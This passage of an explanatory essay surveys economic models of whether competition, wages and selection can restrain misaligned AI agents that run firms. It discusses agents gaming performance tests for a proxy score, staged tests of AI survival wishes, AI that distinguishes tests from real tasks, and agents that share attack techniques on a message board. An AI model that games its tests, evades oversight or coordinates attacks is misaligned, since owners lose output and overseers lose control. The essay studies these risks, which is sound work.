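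These were staged tests, and they do not show that any model has a lasting wish to survive. Hadfield and Koh also cite researchers who question whether language models have stable preferences. Even a model with a stable wish to survive might not care whether the firm does. A human manager loses his job if his paint factory closes, but an AI model managing that factory may still be running a thousand others. Retraining could threaten the model's goals more than the firm's bankruptcy would.

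**Comparison with rivals** can work even if the manager feels no fear, provided the owner uses it to decide which model to keep. Suppose her AI manager wastes $50,000 a month, and monthly profit varies by $200,000 (one standard deviation) for reasons outside its control. She would need 64 months of results for the waste to equal two standard errors. If four-fifths of that variance comes from shocks that hit every factory, she would need only 26 months if she compared her factory with one similar rival, and 13 if she compared it with the average of very many.

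Comparing a firm with its rivals reveals waste only if the rivals don't waste money in the same way. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent, within a firm or in different firms, may make the same mistakes. If every factory uses the same model and each wastes $50,000 a month, comparing them won't reveal the waste, even over many months, because it cancels out along with the shocks they share.

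With AI managers, an owner may also be able to compare performance without rival firms. A monopolist can't watch two chief executives run the same company in the same year, but she could give two AI models the same records and compare their decisions. She could also test a model without telling it whether the task is real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen modelled such tests in 2024. As *Friend or Foe* recounts, if the AI can't reliably remember earlier tasks and the principal can run enough tests, she does as well as she would with an agent that shared her aims. Some misaligned agents reveal themselves in the tests, and the others behave well to avoid detection. The result fails if the AI can tell a test from a real task. Holmstrom argued that competition between agents is useful only for the information it yields, so cheap testing would make rival firms less necessary to the owner.

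**The value of a saving**, D, depends on the owner's profits, not the manager's feelings. In Raith's model, closer competition drives some firms out and leaves more customers for each of the others. If that raises D from 60 to 90, an AI manager with no fear of closure (B = 0) achieves low costs with probability 0.45 instead of 0.30. AI might also make it much cheaper to start a firm, which would have the opposite effect on D. Without fear of closure, competition affects effort in this formula only through D.

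**Exit** doesn't depend on the manager's motives either, because a firm that can't pay its bills closes whatever its manager wants. But if every paint factory uses the same model in the same way, closures can't favor better managers. If the factories use different models, new factories can copy the best AI manager exactly, which removes one obstacle to selection among firms run by people.

Competition among the agents themselves might also reduce rents. Carlier and Davidson suggest that this pressure could be stronger among AI agents than among workers, because copying an AI is easier than training a person. They quote economists who argue that a principal could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. Copies of a single model would all have the same incentive problem, though, so the owner would need bidders whose incentive problems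 differ. She would also need the bidders not to cooperate against her.

### Fewer and larger firms

All of these channels except testing inside the firm assume that the owner has rivals. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might leave very few rivals. Large firms have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more output, but Dai thinks they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Much of this cost comes from employees wanting different things, which leads to office politics, audits and withheld information. If all the workers were AI agents that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of that cost would disappear.

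By cutting coordination costs, AI agents could leave an industry with room for fewer firms. Suppose a firm with n workers has fixed costs of $10 million and coordination costs of cn², with c = $10. Its cost per worker is 10,000,000/n + cn, which is lowest at 1,000 workers. An industry that needs 20,000 workers then has room for 20 firms of that size. If AI agents cut c by 99 per cent, to 10 cents, the lowest-cost size rises to 10,000 workers and the industry has room for only two firms.

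Dai also expected monopolies in different industries to merge. Suppose a pigment monopolist supplies a paint monopolist, pigment costs $2 a can to make, there are no other costs, and at a price of P dollars customers buy 10 − P million cans. If the firms are separate, each adds its own margin, so paint sells for $8 a can and the firms make $12 million between them. If they merge, the most profitable price is $6 and profit is $16 million, so the owners and their customers both gain. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy. He thought some governments might nationalise their industries and put them under such a system.

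Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that conflicting aims were the main source of cost. In his experience of large companies, he shared the company's goals but found its plan too big and complicated to understand. Even perfectly loyal agents would still have to tell one another what they were doing. If shared goals removed only half the coordination cost in the example, the lowest-cost firm would have about 1,400 workers and the industry would still have room for 14 firms.

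Dai answered that a giant firm could run each division almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when the divisions would benefit from coordinating. Shah pointed out that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner could no longer learn from seeing which companies succeed. Separate accounts for each division would help, as Dai suggested, but the owner can't tell from them whether the firm's only paint division is well run if no other paint maker exists.

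Hadfield and Koh give Dai's argument some support from economics. Economists have attributed the limits on firm size to bureaucracy, agency problems and the difficulty of passing on knowledge, among other things. To Hadfield and Koh, these obstacles seem intrinsic to people and not to AI. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy what one agent learns on the job to all the others, so the firms that produce most may also improve fastest. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each operating in many industries.

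They are more cautious than Dai about the result. People may find AI agents hard to control or work with, which would create organisational problems that human employees don't create in the same way. AI may also speed up research and open new markets, where other firms could appear. A large firm need not have market power, and market power need not harm customers. A company that operates in fifty industries might still face two or three strong rivals in each, which may be enough for comparison. If four-fifths of the noise is shared, comparing a firm with 19 rivals leaves 21 per cent of the noise, comparing it with one rival leaves 40 per cent, and having no rivals leaves all of it.

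Dai's argument assumes that the agents share the chief executive's goals. If they do, and she owns the firm, she has little agency problem left and hardly needs competition to protect her, although customers and neighbours might still need it. But copies of one model could share each other's goals but not hers. Their firm would save the same coordination costs and could grow just as large. She would then have few other firms to compare it with, and no employee would have a reason to tell her that something was wrong.

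## A model in which prices restrain AI agents

A firm's rivals might restrain its AI agent even if nobody compares the firms and none is in danger of closing, because the firms all hire from the same pool of workers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how this could work. When AI agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes useful work more profitable for each agent's firm. But the neglect also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, which can undo the restraint.

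### What the agent chooses

In the model, many small, identical firms each own computing capacity A and put an AI agent in charge of it. The agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task the owner did not authorise. A software firm's agent might, for example, spend computing time on passing its performance tests without producing the software the firm wanted. The owner then hires workers to go with the useful capacity, and the firm produces

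y = zL^ℓ a^γ,

where L is labour and z is productivity. The exponents ℓ and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour and to useful capacity.

The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit, X is total diversion by all firms, and m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a common loss. The last term, f(b), is a proxy score, which is worth nothing to the owner. In the main version it is

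f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score. Diverting a little more adds ψ/(b₀ + b) to the score, so the reward shrinks as diversion grows and has halved by the time b reaches b₀. The agent diverts capacity until this reward equals the expected profit it gives up.

The owner knows what her agent is maximising but can't control how it uses the capacity. Firms in the model never close, so the threat of closure can't motivate the agent. It does useful work only because profit is part of its objective.

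### How falling wages restrain diversion

Suppose ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, as in Pinter's main example, and every agent goes from diverting nothing to diverting half its capacity. At the old wage, firms would want 21 per cent fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage has to fall by 13 per cent before firms will hire them all again. At this new wage, an extra unit of useful capacity adds

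γTa^(γ−1)

to profit, where T combines productivity with the number of workers. Since γ is less than 1, this rises as a falls. With half the capacity diverted, it is 74 per cent higher than before, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting further.

Even at the old wage, the value of the remaining units of capacity would have risen by 59 per cent, which is most of that increase. Each firm gets less from every additional unit, so the units it still has are worth more when it has fewer of them. The labour market adds the fairly small remainder.

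The same mechanism also works against owners. If agents at other firms start to behave better, those firms want more workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable for an owner's agent, so the agent diverts more.

### The common loss

After production, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's output. Its probability is

q = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. If the loss occurs, everyone keeps a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. Pinter gives two reasons to expect such a link. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage other firms, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a failure at one firm may spread through software that many firms share.

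The common loss reduces profit but leaves the proxy score unchanged. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test even if its firm later loses most of its income. As total diversion rises, agents therefore expect to gain less from useful work, while the score is worth as much to them as before. This pushes them to divert more, which counteracts the effect of lower wages.

### Three outcomes from the same numbers

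In the main example, A = T = 1, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. The values for the common loss are extreme. It destroys 99 per cent of output and has a 39 per cent chance of happening if agents divert a tenth of their capacity.

If nobody diverted anything, the first small amount of diversion would add to the score at a rate of 0.23 and reduce profit at a rate of 0.20, so agents divert at least a little. Without the common loss, they would stop at about 1.4 per cent of capacity. With it, there are three levels of diversion at which agents correctly expect the total and none would gain by changing its choice.

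| Capacity diverted | Chance of common loss | Output | Share of profit the firm expects to keep | Profit from one more useful unit, before the loss | The same, after allowing for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 86% | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 18% | 0.284 | 0.051 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 2.3% | 1.05 | 0.024 |

Wages are a third lower in the last row than in the first, and another unit of useful capacity adds five times as much to profit. But the firm expects to keep so little of that profit that the agent prefers the proxy score.

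Which outcome occurs depends on what agents expect. Suppose they all expect total diversion to be one percentage point above one of these levels. They respond by diverting about 0.6 points more near the lowest level and about 0.4 points more near the highest. Both responses are smaller than agents expected, so their expectations fall back toward the original level. Near the middle level they divert about 1.4 points more, so their expectations move further away. Pinter notes that this is one way agents might revise expectations, and that the model does not specify how an economy would move between the outcomes.

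Even in the best outcome, an owner loses more from diversion by other firms' agents than from diversion by her own. At the going wage, her own agent's diversion costs her about 1 per cent of her profit, while the common loss, which comes from everyone's diversion, costs her an expected 14 per cent. Controlling her own agent better would recover the 1 per cent but would not noticeably reduce the common loss, because one small firm barely affects total diversion.

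### When the proxy score matters more

The number of possible outcomes changes with ψ, the weight the agent puts on the proxy score.

| Weight on the proxy score (ψ) | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0167 | No diversion |
| 0.0167 to 0.020 | No diversion, or either of two positive levels |
| 0.020 to 0.0272 | Low, middle or high diversion |
| Above 0.0272 | High diversion only |

An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective without acting on it. If ψ is below 0.020 and no other agent diverts, even the first unit of diversion would cost more in profit than it adds to the score.

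The danger is greatest near the upper threshold. As ψ rises towards 0.0272, the low level of diversion climbs gradually from 3 per cent to about 15 per cent. Just above 0.0272, the only remaining outcome is diversion of about 90 per cent, and owners who had seen only the gradual rise might not realise how close they were to that jump. If agents then went on expecting high diversion, ψ would have to fall below 0.0167, a cut of nearly 40 per cent, before the high outcome disappeared.

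There is only one outcome whenever

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1.

In the example, the left-hand side is 1.7. A value above 1 makes several outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the chance of a common loss were fixed, the model would always have only one outcome.

### Buying too much capacity

So far we have taken each firm's capacity as given. Now suppose owners choose how much to install. Each owner accounts for her own agent's diversion but ignores her effect on wages and on the common loss, because one firm's effect is tiny. As a result, owners as a group can install too much capacity.

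Pinter shows this in an example with a milder common loss and a stronger proxy motive (ξ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5, ψ = 0.12). Each owner installs one unit of capacity, and agents divert 34 per cent of it. Measured in household welfare, the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit but brings society only 0.141. Welfare would be highest if each firm installed 0.86 units.

The gap of 0.059 has three parts. The first, 0.012, arises because wages rise when all firms expand, and agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which encourages agents to divert still more and adds 0.003. The remaining 0.044 is the direct harm from making the loss more likely. In this example, about three-quarters of the gap is ordinary external harm, like the pollution from the paint factory, except that the owners are among the people harmed.

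The wage part of the gap disappears if owners hire before the agent acts, but the other two parts remain. An owner then has an extra reason to hire, because more workers make useful work more valuable and so discourage diversion. In a one-industry economy all firms compete for the same workers, so the possible levels of diversion stay the same, while wages rise and owners receive less.

A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), describes another cause of overinvestment. In its model, firms race for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and they invest more than the technology's return to society justifies. Owners in Pinter's model do not race, so both causes could be present in a real AI boom.

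### More capacity can also reduce diversion

When there are two industries, there can instead be a case for installing more capacity. Suppose customers want software together with the devices that run it. If device makers install more AI capacity, they make more devices, and software becomes scarcer relative to devices. The price of software rises, which gives the software firms' agents a reason to divert less.

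Pinter constructs an example in which agents in the software industry divert 61 per cent of their capacity and agents in the device industry divert 0.25 per cent. Adding a little capacity in the device industry lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units per unit added and raises welfare. Adding capacity in the software industry raises diversion by 0.63 units per unit added and lowers welfare. A small charge on software firms' capacity would raise welfare, while one on device makers' capacity would lower it. Applying the same charge to both industries would raise welfare slightly, with a gain worth 0.047 per cent of consumption if the charge equalled 10 per cent of the average marginal cost of capacity.

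This reversal depends on the device agents running out of ways to game their tests almost at once. In the example, their b₀ is 0.0001, so the reward for further diversion halves after a tiny amount. With b₀ at 0.001 (and ψ raised in proportion), expanding the device industry increases total diversion, although welfare still rises because of the extra output. With b₀ at 0.03, the expansion lowers welfare. Expansion also stops restraining the software agents if customers can easily replace software with devices, because the price of software then rises too little to make up for higher wages. A government would need to know a lot about each industry to set separate charges correctly.

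### Paying for better checks

Owners can also spend money on checks that make the proxy score less appealing, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Pinter lets the weight ψ fall with the amount of checking, so each owner has to choose how much capacity and checking to buy.

When all owners check more, diversion falls, but by less than each owner expects. As other firms' agents return to useful work, wages rise, which weakens the incentive of each owner's own agent. In one numerical example, owners check enough to cut ψ by 56 per cent, but agents still divert 37 per cent of their capacity. Holding the chance of a common loss fixed, the fall in diversion from a little more checking is about 6 per cent smaller when every firm does it than when only one does.

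Owners therefore spend slightly too much on checks when there is no common loss. If there is a common loss, checks also protect other firms, and because owners ignore that benefit, they may spend too much or too little.

A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checks raises welfare if owners start from the mix that suits them best and the feedback from the common loss is not too strong. Useful output does not fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Diversion and the chance of a common loss both fall.

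### One controller for many firms

In the main model, each agent is too small to affect wages or the common loss, but a single AI supplier that coordinated the agents of many firms could affect both. Pinter assumes that such a supplier maximises its client firms' combined profits and proxy scores.

The controller accounts for two effects that separate agents ignore. Diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which partly offsets their lost output and so encourages the controller to divert more. But diversion also makes all its clients more likely to suffer a common loss, which encourages the controller to divert less.

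Either effect can be stronger. With the values in the paper's controller example (ψ = 0.12, ρ = 0.5) and no common loss, many separate agents would divert 33 per cent of capacity, and one controller for the whole economy would divert 49 per cent. If ξ = 1 instead, diverting all capacity would create a 63 per cent chance of losing half of all income. Separate agents would then divert 38 per cent, and the single controller 24 per cent. So if AI leaves the economy with a few giant firms, as Dai expected, wages might restrain their agents less, but the agents would have more reason to avoid a common loss.

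### More automation and smaller stocks of AI

In another extension, AI takes over tasks that people used to do. At any given level of diversion, this weakens the restraint from wages, because labour matters less to production. But it also makes useful AI work more productive. In Pinter's example, which holds capacity fixed, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent when labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent. If automation also led firms to install more capacity, diversion might not fall.

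Another version of the model follows the economy over time, with households saving to build the next year's AI capacity. If a common loss destroys 20 per cent of income, households save less, and capacity is 20 per cent lower the next year. Useful capacity is then scarcer, so agents divert 7.5 per cent of it instead of 10, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. The market therefore restrains agents more after a loss, but this effect fades as saving rebuilds capacity.

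### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that the agent values profit. Halving the weight on profit has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling ψ. In the main example, reducing the weight by a sixth would push the economy past the threshold beyond which only high diversion remains. An agent that put no weight on profit would divert everything, however far wages fell. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing time. That is possible, but would depend on how people trained the agent and set its budget.

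The feedback from the common loss also depends on the loss reducing the proxy score by a smaller proportion than it reduces profit. If it reduced both by the same proportion, it would no longer encourage diversion, although diversion would still make the loss more likely.

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people can neither fully specify an AI agent's objectives in human terms nor verify them from outside, so they may be unable to detect misalignment. Wages could still restrain such an agent, because its response to them doesn't depend on what the owner knows. But the owner would have to guess how much capacity or checking to buy. She might also hire the wrong number of workers if she couldn't tell useful capacity from diverted capacity.

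The one-industry model has no selection effect because all its firms are identical and none exits. This omission matters most in the worst outcome, where agents divert 87 per cent of capacity. A firm whose agent diverted nothing would then earn twice as much as its rivals before any common loss, compared with only 1 per cent more in the best outcome. If owners could find such an agent and expand, high diversion might not last, though the common loss would almost certainly come first. Pinter leaves competition between AI suppliers to later work and holds the agents' objectives fixed, whereas evolutionary models let selection change them.

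### Asking language models for the numbers

The three-outcome example shows what is possible in the model, but its values may not be realistic. To get rough estimates of plausible values, Pinter asked four language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, about a hypothetical British economy of 10,000 identical software firms. Each language model estimated three times how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common loss, how likely such a loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive it.

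| | Main example | Central answers from the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion without a common loss | 1.4% | 1% to 6.5% |
| Chance of a common loss at 10% diversion | 39% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income that survives the loss | 1% | 80% to 90% |

Each of the twelve central answers leads to a single outcome. Across the twelve, diversion ranges from 1.0 to 6.6 per cent and the chance of common loss ranges from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The feedback from the common loss adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

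These values are opinions, and most of the reassuring result comes directly from them. The language models' answers already included low diversion without a common loss, so the model adds only that the common loss would not raise it much. The language models also disagreed about what counts as diversion. Some answers concerned an agent that manipulates tests inside its own firm, and others concerned one that affects systems many firms share. Pinter could not verify which exact versions replied, and some later replies mentioned earlier messages, although each reply was supposed to come from a fresh conversation. The language models were also assessing the conduct of AI systems of their own general kind.

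The language models' less favourable answers give quite different results. Each of the 36 scenarios in their answers leads to a single outcome, but two imply a chance of common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter also combined values from within the ranges given for each input in one reply, and found three possible outcomes, with diversion of zero, 8.5 and 28 per cent. None of the language models' answers contained that combination or indicated how likely it is.

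## Models of selection and rivalry among AI agents

Pinter's model holds the agents' goals fixed and gives every firm the same kind of agent. Other models relax one of these assumptions. In some, a user can choose among AI suppliers with different biases. In others, successful agents multiply, so the mix of agents changes over time.

### Choosing among biased suppliers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI models, none of whose goals fully match hers. Suppose a paint factory's owner buys pigment from one of two mills, North and South. The right pigment for an order saves her $10,000 and the wrong one saves nothing. North's pigment is right for 60 per cent of orders, but only an AI adviser can tell which ones. Each mill funds one adviser. Each adviser values the owner's saving as much as she does, but it also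 adds $6,000 to the value of its own mill's pigment and subtracts $6,000 from the value of the other's.

The model requires that some weighted mix of the suppliers' interests comes close to the user's. For every action a she might take and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here u is what the outcome is worth to the user and U_i is what it is worth to supplier i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error. With equal weights on the two advisers in the example, their biases cancel and ε is zero, even though neither adviser's interests are close to the owner's.

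Collina and colleagues study a setting in which each supplier commits to a way of behaving by deploying an AI model, and the user tests all the models and uses the one that serves her best. They prove that in any equilibrium, where no supplier would gain by changing its own model alone, the user is at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model.

To see why, suppose she were much worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. Any supplier could then win her over by offering that model. If none does, each supplier must like the present outcome at least as much as the one in which she uses the aligned model. The present outcome is then also at least as good by any weighted mix of the suppliers' interests. One such mix nearly matches her own interests, so she can't be much worse off.

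The table gives average payoffs per order in the example.

| What the owner's adviser does | Owner | North's adviser | South's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends North's pigment | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Recommends the right pigment | $10,000 | $11,200 | $8,800 |

If North's adviser had no rival, it would always recommend North's pigment, and the owner would save no more than she could without advice. South's adviser can win her over with accurate advice and raise its payoff from zero to $8,800. North's adviser can then win her back only by being just as accurate.

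Now suppose both advisers favour North. Accurate advice would win the owner over, but it would cut an adviser's payoff from $12,000 to $11,200, so neither offers it. Any additional adviser with the same bias would also withhold it. No weighting can cancel a bias that all the advisers share. The error ε is now $6,000, and the guarantee limits the owner's loss to $12,000, which is useless when only $10,000 is at stake. If every adviser already gave accurate advice, none could gain by stopping, but nothing would lead them to start. A single adviser with the opposite bias would restore the guarantee, however many others favoured North.

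Collina and colleagues also show that a large enough group of suppliers will probably meet the condition if their errors are independent and each supplier is right on average. By their formula, 254 suppliers are enough to be 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.1 when there are two actions, two states and payoffs from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is conservative. Independence is the harder requirement to meet, because suppliers that train their models on similar data may make similar mistakes.

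Their experiments give some reason to doubt it. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of an instruction to rate films, then compared the ratings each version produced with average human ratings. The best weighted combination of these ratings had a squared error about 71 per cent lower than that of the best single version. But the simple average of all the versions did worse than the best single one, which suggests that many of them erred in the same direction. Versions of one instruction are also a poor substitute for rival companies.

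Having several sources of advice doesn't protect the user if the suppliers ignore one another. In one of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose interests add up to her own. If each decides what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, her average payoff is 1.67, compared with the 2 she would get if she knew the truth.

The theorem also assumes that the user can work out how well each model would serve her. If she can't, a supplier whose model only looks good in tests could keep her as a customer. And its guarantee covers only the user's interests, so if she wants to dump waste in a river, competition among suppliers will give her a model that helps her do it.

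### Machines that copy themselves

In the pigment example, the advisers' biases never change. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) instead lets the mix of AI systems depend on which ones make the most copies of themselves.

In their model, each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one period. The software divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines that carry the same software. Owners can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity the machine gets, and the total supply is fixed.

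Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of electricity. A machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, each of which can become a new machine or a unit of goods. The table shows two ways the economy can keep going.

| | Machines | Electricity for each | New machines from each | Goods from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines only | 3,000 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

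In the efficient economy, people get 1,000 units of goods every period, the most the economy can sustain. An error in copying software could produce a machine that makes 1.1 new machines and 0.9 units of goods. If its descendants get as much electricity as other machines, it will have about 11 descendants in the 25th generation, while an ordinary machine will have one.

Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what each machine's software does. When buyers pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much, the owner of such a machine earns nothing from the extra copies, so she cuts its electricity and it doesn't spread. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can then be stable, meaning that no small group of altered machines can take it over.

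If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The ones that copy most then multiply fastest, and in the only stable outcome people get no goods. Every firm still maximises its profit, but the price of a machine no longer reflects what its software will do.

Ely and Szentes find that when buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made, the economy with no goods is still the only stable one, however accurate the signal. A machine that copies only slightly too much is hard to distinguish from an efficient one, and as the excess shrinks, the penalty from prices shrinks much faster than the advantage from copying.

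For example, suppose making x extra copies speeds up a machine's growth by x, while prices slow it by 10x². A machine with x = 0.2 gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so it dies out. A machine with x = 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.001, so it spreads. A price signal a hundred times as effective would stop the second machine too, but not one with x = 0.0005.

The result describes the eventual outcome, which may take a very long time to arrive. With the better signal, the machine with an excess of 0.0005 gains only 0.00025 a generation on the others, so its numbers relative to theirs would take about 28,000 generations to grow a thousandfold. The result also depends on machines passing on their software without people correcting it. If owners could reinstall a trusted version in every new machine, extra copying would give the altered software no lasting advantage.

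### Agents that police one another

People in that economy still buy the machines and control the electricity. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes they lack even this control and asks whether AI agents could make one another keep serving people.

In his model, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and an agent must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each agent gives a share s of its beer to people and uses the rest to expand. A fixed number of farms close at random each period, unlike in the simulated market in the next section, where firms can go bankrupt. Agents that invest more in expansion are more likely to take over the vacant places, so sharing with people slows an agent's growth. Each agent follows written principles, called a constitution, and can read a potential partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

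Selfish agents outcompete an agent that shares with people and trades with everyone. The sharing agent could refuse to trade with agents that don't share, but then an agent that shares and trades with everyone can do just as well without enforcing anything. A further rule could exclude agents that don't enforce sharing, but nobody would enforce that rule. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules has this weakness, because agents lose nothing by dropping the last rule, then the one before it, and so on. A population of purely selfish agents is stable.

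A rule that refers to itself avoids the problem. Agents with this rule refuse to trade with any agent that lacks even one of their rules, including this one. When agents of another type are rare, they have almost nobody to trade with, so they die out.

This protection fails if too many selfish agents appear at once. When a fraction u of the agents are selfish and each type can trade only with its own, selfish agents expand in proportion to u and enforcers in proportion to (1 − s)(1 − u). If enforcers share half their beer, selfish agents grow faster once they are more than a third of the population. Random changes will eventually push them past that point, and reversing this is harder because enforcers must then exceed two-thirds of the population. In a population of ten in which rare changes are equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that enforcers prevail about 0.2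 per cent of the time.

Chassang's remedy makes the enforcers' rule depend on how common they are. When they are a minority, they keep all their beer and trade with anyone. They share with people and exclude other types only when they have a large enough majority. If changes are rare and the thresholds are high enough, a population of such pragmatic enforcers and selfish agents consists only of enforcers at least half the time. But people get nothing while the enforcers wait for a majority.

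Chassang also tested these rules in simulations with 100 farms, where an OpenAI language model made the decisions and revised the constitutions after each round. Every farm began with the same constitution, and each simulation ran ten times for 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
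| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that don't enforce the rules | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Adding the self-referring rule hardly increased the amount people received, because agents refused so many trades that they made less beer. Pragmatic enforcement did better throughout than the two simpler forms. However, sharing declined in every simulation, and by the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6 per cent under the first three constitutions. Agents usually dropped their commitments gradually, by weakening them, making them conditional or replacing them with notes on which seeds grew best.

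To save money, these simulations used very high rates of closure and revision, so they do not indicate how quickly real agents might change. Chassang's mechanism also requires agents to know which principles their partners follow, and publishing a constitution does not prove that an agent follows it. The mechanism requires many separate producers as well. If AI leads to a few giant firms, as Dai expected, an agent that misbehaves may have little need for outside partners.

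Agents can also spread bad habits without copying themselves. Chassang points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents passed techniques to one another on a shared message board. One agent's mistaken account of how its task was scored also persuaded later agents. Selection could act on such techniques and beliefs much faster than on whole agents or firms.

### Helpfulness as insurance

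Sharing resources with people slows an AI agent's growth, but the practice might survive if people reward the agents that do it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models groups of AI copies that run on the same software and equipment. Some copies spend resources on helping people, while others use all their resources to multiply. Occasionally a failure hits the whole group, and people help copies recover.

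A group of AI agents gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people in general. If its help makes people richer and they run more AI systems of every kind, groups that gave no help benefit just as much. Helpfulness survives only if people are more likely to restore the copies that helped them.

Suppose that in four periods out of five, a selfish copy leaves two copies and a helpful one leaves one. In the fifth, there is a failure, after which people restore every helpful copy, and selfish copies disappear unless someone restores them by mistake. An entirely helpful group survives but never grows, while an entirely selfish group doubles each period until the first failure, when it disappears if people make no mistakes. With a fraction f of helpful copies, the group's size is multiplied by 2 − f in a normal period and by f in a failure, so its long-run growth is fastest when f is 40 per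 cent. The table shows what happens if some selfish copies also recover.

| Selfish copies that recover from a failure | Helpful share that grows fastest |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| A third or more | None |

The result in this example is the same whether selfish copies recover because people misjudge them or because they can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find a threshold for each factor in their own model. If people identify helpful copies too inaccurately, selection favours no helpfulness, even when AI systems depend entirely on people to recover. If AI systems can restore themselves well enough, selection favours no helpfulness even when people judge perfectly. The incentive to be helpful can also disappear as AI systems multiply, because people then have too little help to offer each one.

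People may stop distinguishing between AI systems, too. Suppose a factory owner must spend $5,000 to find out which AI systems have been helpful, and the better behaviour that results is worth $20 to each of 1,000 owners. The total benefit is $20,000, but the owner who pays for the check gets only $20 of it. Pinter's owners may spend too little on checks for a similar reason.

Punishing unhelpful AI systems may not solve the problem either. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge behaviour imperfectly, weak penalties don't discourage selfishness, while very strong ones can increase the advantage of appearing helpful or evading control. Even when penalties work, their effect may not last after people lift them. Selection may also favour too little helpfulness for people to survive alongside AI, so the fact that AI systems still do useful work may not be good evidence that people are safe.

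### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection would tend to make AI systems selfish. According to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, he argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. Boudry and Friederich do not find this compelling as it stands. They argue that evolution is less Darwinian when someone directs it from above. In their view, the selection of AI systems by human buyers resembles domestication. A farmer who breeds only from calm cattle will end up with calmer cattle, though the animals still compete to reproduce.

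A companion model to Lo and Zhao's gives this reply some support. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies of an agent that must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In their example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. In the fastest-growing group, 80 per cent of copies do the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. If the environment rewarded only the task, selection would favour copies that always did it. Selection in this model favours whatever behaviour the environment rewards, whether or not it is selfish.

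Hendrycks's conclusion is therefore too general, but the comparison with domestication assumes that people can see the traits they are selecting for and control what reproduces, and either assumption may not hold for AI. A farmer can usually tell which cattle are calm. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers choose every machine they buy but can't see exactly what its software does, so they can still end up with no goods. A farmer also decides which animals breed, but people have no such control in Chassang's model, and in Lo and Zhao's they lose it as AI systems learn to recover without help. For now, companies decide which AI models to train and how many copies to run, so the selection of whole models looks more like domestication, though the spread of ideas among agents on an unauthorised message board does not.

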